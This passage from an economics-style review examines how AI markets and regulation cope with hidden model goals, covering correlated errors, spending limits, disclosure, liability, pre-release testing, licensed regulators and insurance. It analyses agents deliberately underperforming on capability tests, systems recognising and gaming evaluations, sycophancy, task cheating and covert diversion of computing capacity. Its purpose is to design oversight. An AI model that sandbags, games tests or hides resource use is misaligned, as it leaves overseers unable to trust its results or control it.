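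Newer studies mostly agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that judges from two different model families made more similar errors than two models of different sizes from the same family.

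Answers from different models still vary more than repeated answers from one model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) estimated an error correlation of 0.80 within a single model and 0.42 across six models of similar accuracy. At a correlation of 0.42, averaging any number of models reduces random error no more than averaging 2.4 independent ones would.

Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave 0.2 to 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on each of the ten benchmarks. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) that the best forecasting groups combined accurate models that made different errors.

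However, shared mistakes about facts don't directly violate market alignment. All the providers in the model have the same information, so if that information is poor, even a perfectly aligned system would do badly, and $U^*$ falls. Kim and colleagues' results therefore matter for the theorem mainly as a hint that similar training may also produce shared goals, which would raise $\varepsilon$.

Two findings give more direct reasons to expect some shared goals. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's ratings made models more sycophantic, and many developers train on such ratings. Gray Swan's cheating rates differed widely between models, but no model was biased in the opposite direction. If every agent gives some weight to getting a task counted as done without doing it, every mix of their goals does too. A buyer would then do better to look for the agent with the smallest bias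 than to rely on rivals' biases to cancel out.

### Terms for an agent whose goals nobody knows

The user in Collina and colleagues' model always makes the final decision, so their theorems apply to AI systems that give advice. An AI agent that acts for its owner can do damage directly. Bergemann and colleagues study such agents using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for good rules when other parties have private information.

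An AI agent knows its own goals, abilities and information about the world, but its owner doesn't. The owner commits to a rule that sets the agent's permissions or rewards based on its test results or its statements about itself. The agent then learns more about the situation and acts. In the examples below, the owner can observe and limit the action but can't check whether it suited the situation.

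An agent that can solve 90 of 100 test problems can deliberately solve only 60, but an agent that can solve only 60 can't score 90. A high score therefore proves that an agent has the ability, but a low score doesn't prove that it lacks ability. Agents can't prove they are aligned in the same way, because an agent with any goals can claim to be aligned.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the owner loses nothing by considering only rules under which the agent's best choice is to report its type honestly and then follow instructions. This is a version of the revelation principle. The rule has to discourage lying and disobedience in combination, since an agent could hide an ability in order to get loose permissions and then use that ability.

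#### A spending limit

Suppose an agent decides how much to spend on a task. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent observes this amount but wants to spend $b$ more. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount. If the owner knows $b$ and can set only an upper limit, the best limit is $1-b$, as long as $b$ is at most one half. This limit prevents some overspending on expensive tasks but occasionally forces the agent to spend too little.

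Now suppose there are two types of agent, and the less capable one can't handle spending above 0.8.

| How bias changes with ability | Capable agent's bias and ideal limit | Less capable agent's bias and ideal limit | Can the owner use both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable, less biased | 0.1, limit 0.9 | 0.3, limit 0.7 | Yes |
| More capable, more biased | 0.4, limit 0.6 | 0.1, limit 0.8 | No |

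When the capable agent is less biased, it gets the looser limit and has no reason to hide its ability. The other agent would like that limit but can't pass the test. The owner does as well as if it knew each agent's type.

When the capable agent is more biased, it would fail the test on purpose to get the limit of 0.8, so the owner can do no better than set one limit for both types. If the two types are equally common, the best common limit is about 0.71, and the average loss is 11% higher than if the owner knew the types. Keeping two separate limits would be worse, because every agent would end up with the looser one. This is a problem for safety policies that restrict models after high scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a model whose goals are better served by fewer restrictions has an incentive to underperform.

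#### When ability reveals nothing about goals

Suppose next that every agent is fully capable and the owner knows only how likely each bias is. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, if no possible bias is too large, one limit does at least as well as any menu of permissions. With average bias $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the best limit is

$$1 - \sqrt{\bar b^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

There is no point in asking the agent about its goals, because it will say whatever gets it the loosest limit.

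The single limit can still work well. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best limit is 0.78. It reduces the owner's expected loss from 0.050 to 0.033, while an owner who knew the exact bias could reduce it to 0.031. In this example, a limit set without knowing the agent's actual goals provides about 90% of the benefit of knowing them. The owner still needs to know roughly how large the bias might be, and must know its direction, because a spending limit doesn't stop an agent that wants to spend too little.

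The owner also needs to see what it is limiting. Bergemann and colleagues describe rewards as futile if the owner can measure neither the agent's action nor the situation. An agent that secretly diverts computing capacity is close to this case, although a rough measure such as the computing bill may help.

### Using one agent to discipline another

An owner with two agents can do better if their biases are opposed. Suppose both do the same task, and one wants to spend 0.2 too much and the other 0.2 too little. The owner doesn't observe these numbers but knows that the biases are equal and opposite. The owner can then reduce both agents' rewards in proportion to the square of their disagreement. In Bergemann and colleagues' solution, a strong enough penalty cuts each agent's error from 0.2 to 0.02, and a stronger one cuts it further. A more complicated reward works for unequal biases, as long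 as they have opposite signs and the owner knows how one depends on the other.

This resembles Collina and colleagues' result, but the owner here designs the competition and has to know more about the biases. It fails for the same reason if the agents share a bias. Two agents that are both biased toward spending 0.2 too much already agree, so a penalty for disagreement changes nothing. The agents also have to act independently, which is doubtful if one company runs both, as in Pinter's model, where a single controller runs many firms' AI.

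In theory, the owner can achieve even more by using what the agents know about each other. The owner can score each agent's report about itself by how well it predicts the other agents' reports, and tie such large rewards to the scores that no agent gains by lying. Under certain conditions, this lets the owner achieve any outcome the agents can produce. But the owner has to know what each type of agent believes about the others, and the rewards must have no upper limit.

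A weaker AI could also monitor a stronger one. Suppose the monitor can see the strong agent's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but has a bias of its own. If the monitor could choose any reward for the agent, it would replace the agent's bias with its own. Bergemann and colleagues instead have the monitor choose from a menu with one reward scheme for each possible agent bias. The correct scheme cancels the agent's bias exactly. Under any other scheme, the agent would sometimes take an extreme action that the monitor strongly dislikes, so the monitor chooses the correct one. The owner needs to know only the largest bias the monitor might have.

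The solution relies on the monitor measuring the strong agent's bias exactly. If the monitor makes an honest mistake and underestimates the bias by 0.05, the agent takes the extreme action in 5% of cases. When the monitor's own bias is at most 0.1, the resulting loss is roughly eight times the loss from an uncorrected bias of 0.05.

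## Can disclosure, certification, liability or insurance repair the market?

Buyers may not need to inspect an AI system's internals if somebody else can vouch for it or pay for its mistakes. Sellers can disclose test results, auditors can certify systems, courts can make firms pay for harm, and insurers can charge more for riskier systems. Each remedy depends on what a different party knows, so a problem that undermines one may not undermine another.

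### Disclosure

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers might reveal hidden quality even when no law requires it. Suppose AI systems are worth anything from 0 to 100 to a buyer, and every value is equally likely. Each seller knows what its system is worth and can prove it for free, but cannot lie. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 50. Sellers of systems worth more than 50 would then do better to disclose. The remaining silent systems would be worth 25 on average, so sellers of systems worth more than 25 would disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers treat silence as a sign of the worst quality.

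Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs money. If a credible audit costs 10, sellers of systems worth less than 20 stay silent, because unaudited systems sell for 10 on average and an audit would raise the price by less than 10.

The cost of an audit deters more sellers when fewer buyers understand audits. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of buyers understand them and take a seller's silence as a sign of low value, while everyone else pays 50 for any system. An audit is then profitable only for systems worth at least $20/\lambda$. Half of the sellers disclose if 40% of buyers understand audits, and none do if 20% or fewer understand them.

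Some buyers may be able to read an audit but infer nothing when a seller doesn't provide one. If half of all buyers value a system at 50 when its seller discloses nothing, sellers of systems worth less than 33 stay silent even when disclosure is free. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2003 finding by Fishman and Hagerty that voluntary disclosure can fail when some customers don't understand it, and that a legal duty to disclose can then improve welfare. They also cite a 2009 finding by Board that competition can weaken the incentive to disclose.

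Unravelling also requires sellers to know their own quality. Suppose only half of them do, and buyers can't tell a seller with nothing to report from one that is hiding a bad result. Silence is then weaker evidence of low quality. In the example, silent systems sell for about 41, and sellers who know their systems are worth less than that stay silent along with those who don't know. If 90% of sellers don't know, the price of silent systems rises to about 49.

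A law could require sellers to publish every test result, but that would discourage testing. A seller that had to publish would expect an average price of 50 after a test, the same as for a system known to be untested, so it wouldn't pay for the test. When half of sellers know their quality and disclosure is voluntary, a test is worth up to 17 to a seller, because the seller can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. A duty to disclose therefore works much better alongside a duty to test. Even then, sellers can report only what the tests measure.

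### Certification, minimum standards and liability compared

Zhang and colleagues' duopoly model shows how much each policy would have to change. In the earlier example, both firms sell the unreliable system, although society would gain if both upgraded.

Better certification would end this at the threshold given earlier, when about 65% of users understand reliability at the start. If certificates cost 70% less, both firms could settle at high quality, but they could also both stay at low quality. The cost would have to fall by about 84% before a firm gained by upgrading alone. The model assumes that certificates are truthful, but real certifiers may reveal only coarse information, and AI companies can redact some of what embedded evaluators find.

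A minimum standard bans the unreliable system outright. In the model this benefits society if

$$v - \ell - c > 2F,$$

where $v$ is the value to a user of fewer errors, $\ell$ the cost of a slower system, $c$ the extra running cost per user and $F$ the development cost, which both firms now have to pay. In the worked case, $v$ is $10 per user and the gain is $4 million. If the avoided errors cost users only $3 each, the same standard would lose $3 million. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest different standards for different uses, such as a stricter one for professional legal research than for casual drafting.

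Liability makes the unreliable system more expensive to supply, so it works even if users understand nothing. A firm would upgrade alone if selling the unreliable system cost it about $4.50 more per user in expected damages, and both firms would upgrade at about $4.70.

| Policy | Change that rules out low quality by both firms | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | About 65% of users understand reliability at the start, or certificates cost 84% less | Certifiers can measure reliability, and users understand the result |
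| Minimum standard | A ban on the unreliable system | The regulator can measure reliability and judge whether it is worth the cost |
| Liability | About $4.50 more in expected damages per user | Courts can identify the error, the loss and the firm responsible |

Zhang and colleagues assume that liability doesn't affect what users will pay, which suits a fine better than compensation. If firms compensate users for losses, users who understand reliability have less reason to pay extra for it. Without certification, a fine would have to equal 55% of the avoidable losses before a firm would upgrade alone, while compensation would have to cover 69%. Compensating a share $m$ of losses has the same effect on firms as raising the share of users who understand reliability from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + (1-\lambda)m$. Full compensation therefore has the same effect on firms as every user understanding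 reliability.

### Warranties and the limits of liability

A contract can also make the developer bear the consequences of its choices. *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) studies a buyer who can measure the benefits of a system but not how much work the developer put into aligning it. Suppose careful work costs the developer 20 and raises the buyer's average benefit from 60 to 100. At a fixed price, the developer saves 20 by skipping the work. If the developer instead receives the whole benefit and pays the buyer a fixed amount, careful work earns it an extra 40, which exceeds the cost of 20. Yoo and Giannetti prove that this contract achieves the same result as one based on visible effort, as long as the developer is indifferent to risk.

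Few buyers would hand over all their gains, but a warranty does something similar for losses. In the earlier lemons example, the seller of an unsound system could earn 10 by selling it honestly for 20, or 90 by passing it off as sound for 100. Suppose that anyone who sells a system as sound must promise a payment $W$ for faults. If the buyer discovers and proves the fault with probability $d$, the warranty deters the deception when

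$$90 - dW \le 10, \quad \text{or} \quad W \ge \frac{80}{d}.$$

A payment of 80 is enough if buyers always discover the fault. It has to be 800 if they discover one fault in ten, and 8,000 if they discover one in a hundred. Payments this large would tempt buyers to blame the seller for their own mistakes.

Liability also works only if the seller can pay. Suppose a developer with assets of $5 million sells a system with a 1% chance of causing $50 million in damage, and $100,000 of safety work would halve that chance. The work would prevent an expected $250,000 in damage. But the developer can't lose more than $5 million, however much a court awards, so the work would save it an expected $25,000 and it has no financial reason to do it.

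Courts may also struggle to decide whether a loss was caused by the developer, the company that built a product on its model or the customer who used it carelessly. Zhang and colleagues warn that excessive liability could keep new firms out of the market and make AI systems refuse too many harmless requests.

### EU liability and information rules in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive reduces how much a victim has to prove. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that firms put on the market after December 8, 2026. A victim doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, according to the international law firm Reed Smith's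 guide *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Many countries were late in turning the directive into national law. Less than four months before the December 9 deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4. Until a country puts the directive into national law, its residents generally can't rely on it in a claim against a private company.

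The directive does little for most business buyers because it covers harm to natural persons, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) explains. It also doesn't cover lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A company whose agent wastes computing capacity would have to claim under its contract or another law. The contract may not help either, as *Agents IA* reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses caused by its AI agent with the client.

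A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This defence could protect a developer whose model had a hidden objective that no available method could find, but probably not one that failed to run a test other experts already knew how to run. Countries may depart from the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany will keep it for most products.

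The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a podcast interview, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the firms that develop, adapt and sell an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still divided in late October over whether to bring such rules back.

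The 2024 text of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This duty began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers was due to begin a year later. The duty should help companies that build on these models, but it doesn't entitle their customers to the same documents.

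### Testing before wide release

A developer that underestimates a risk may take it even if it would have to pay for all the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use this to argue for compulsory testing. In their two-period model, one developer can release a system to everyone, test it on a limited number of users or hold it back. Using the system may harm the whole population. Everyone sees the test results, but the regulator can't see how risky the developer believes the system to be.

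Suppose a full release of an AI system would be worth $100 million a year to users, who pay all of that to the developer. If the system is harmful, a full release would cause $1 billion of damage a year. Society puts the chance that it is harmful at 20%, and the developer puts it at 5%. Releasing the system to 1% of users brings 1% of the benefit and 1% of any damage. After a year, either release shows whether the system is harmful, and the developer withdraws it if it is. The table gives the expected two-year gain in millions of dollars, assuming that the developer pays for all damage.

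| Choice in the first year | Society's estimate | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back for good | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone | −20 | 145 |
| Test on 1% of users | 79 | 95.5 |

The developer releases the system to everyone, although society would much prefer a test. Charging the developer in advance, based on society's estimate of the damage, would make it choose the test here. But in the full model, where the developer also chooses how many people to test on, it would still choose too many, because it is too confident that the results will be good. The regulator could correct the charge if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be more worried than they were to pay less.

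Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users in a test, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The policy also works if the developer couldn't pay for the damage, because it prevents the release instead of charging the developer afterwards.

If a harmful system passes with probability $r$, society's expected gain from testing falls to $79 - 180r$ million dollars, so testing is worthwhile only if it catches at least 56% of harmful systems. The test could easily fall short of that if systems can recognise it. Some harms may also appear only when many people use a system, as with the common loss in Pinter's model. The policy also depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the developer's estimate of 5% were correct, requiring the test would cost society about $50 million.

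The regulator that Guerreiro and colleagues describe could require a test and then block the release. The AI Act provides for a weaker version of this idea. Its "regulatory sandboxes" let companies test AI systems under supervision before release, though critics doubt how well the sandboxes will work, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

### Licensed private regulators

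Standards and compulsory tests need a regulator that can judge AI systems. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments are unlikely to develop the necessary technology themselves and should create a market for it. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show they met them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee.)

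For example, a government might want high confidence that advanced models can't help terrorists make biological weapons. A group of experts would license firms that were good enough at probing models for this weakness, and would keep checking their work. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms. Customers would learn that a licensed firm had examined the model, without having to understand the tests.

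Regulators could also compete for customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark want them to compete on price and efficiency while the government enforces the quality of their work, but this works only if regulators face a real threat of losing their licence. They cite two cases of weak oversight in other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely protected from liability for their errors. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise Boeing's certification work properly. Competition among AI regulators might also be weak, because if only two or three companies develop a certain kind of AI, there may be too few customers to support several regulators.

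Hadfield and Clark think governments would find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies. Regulators would also have a reason to report rivals that cheated. But governments would still need their own experts.

How the government pays regulators also affects whether AI companies work safely. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, model regulators that decide whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see that decision before they choose whether to work safely. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can discourage that investment. Suppose good tests cost a regulator 1 per company and catch 60% of unsafe ones, and the bounty is 5. If companies stayed unsafe regardless, the regulator would earn 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 per company. But companies that see good tests behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses 1 per company.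 It does better not to invest, and the companies then stay unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. Suppose the payment is 2 per company, good tests cost 1, and the government discovers a missed case with probability $y$. A regulator with good tests earns 1, while one without them expects to earn $2(1-y)$. Regulators therefore invest in good tests if the government discovers more than half of the missed cases. The model matches companies with regulators, so companies cannot shop for a lenient one. If they could, and would pay a lenient regulator an extra 0.5, the government would have to discover more than three-quarters of missed cases. Larger payments would reduce the required share, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can lead to too much regulation when the risks are small.

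### Insurance

Insurance could give an AI system's owner a reason to prevent losses that may never happen. If the owner in the earlier monitoring example were liable for the whole loss from an accident, an insurer that set premiums equal to its expected payouts would charge $100,000 a year without monitoring and $20,000 with it. The owner would spend $30,000 on monitoring to save $80,000 in premiums.

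If an insurer can't check whether the owner monitors the agent, it must charge the same premium either way, and an insured owner has little reason to pay for monitoring. Insurers might therefore tie premiums to audits. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) takes its examples mainly from other kinds of insurance. Owners of commercial property installed new roofs in response to higher premiums, for example, and cyber insurers charge more to companies with poor security or refuse to cover them. But an insurer can inspect a roof much more easily than an AI system's objective.

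Compulsory insurance would also reach owners with few assets, because they would have to pay a premium based on the full expected loss. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, suggest it for high-impact AI systems and expect insurers to demand independent certification. Evaluators would have a system play economic games, such as repeated price-setting, in which its decisions have real stakes, and estimate what it seems to value. They would need access to the system but not its code or weights. A certificate would lapse when the model, its instructions, its tools or its use changed.

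Chen and colleagues also propose a lighter approach, a "safe harbour" for developers that pass such tests and disclose how they trained their models. If a system later caused harm, a court would assume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless somebody proved otherwise. This wouldn't help a developer under strict liability rules like the EU's, where negligence doesn't matter. Elsewhere, a developer whose system recognised the games could gain legal protection as well as customers. Chen and colleagues want regulators to treat this as cheating, like a device that lets a car pass emissions tests but pollute on the road.

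Buyers could also learn about risk from insurance premiums. A buyer could get a quote for each of two agents before choosing, and a large difference would suggest that one was riskier. But this would help only if the insurer knew more about the agents than the buyer did. An insurer relying on claims alone would need about 520 customer-years of data on each model to tell whether it causes a loss in 1% or 3% of customer-years, with a 5% chance of error either way. With 520 customers using each model, the insurer could learn this in a year, but by then the developer might have replaced the model.

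That calculation assumes that losses are independent. Tomei and colleagues note that many companies build on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses across whole industries. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of a loss each year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year. If they all come from a single shared fault, it faces a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The insurer would learn very little about the risk from many years without claims, and much of the premium would pay for the capital it needs to cover 1,000 claims at once. The premium would then depend on how many customers share a model as well as how safe the model is.

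Tomei and colleagues reported in early 2025 that several AI insurance ventures were under way and that some AI providers had offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep up sales. An indemnity gives a provider a reason to avoid losses that customers can prove, but if all providers offer the same one, it doesn't help a buyer choose between them. Insurance premiums likewise reflect only claimed losses. An agent that wasted a tenth of its computing capacity unnoticed might never cause a claim, and could be the cheapest on the market to insure.
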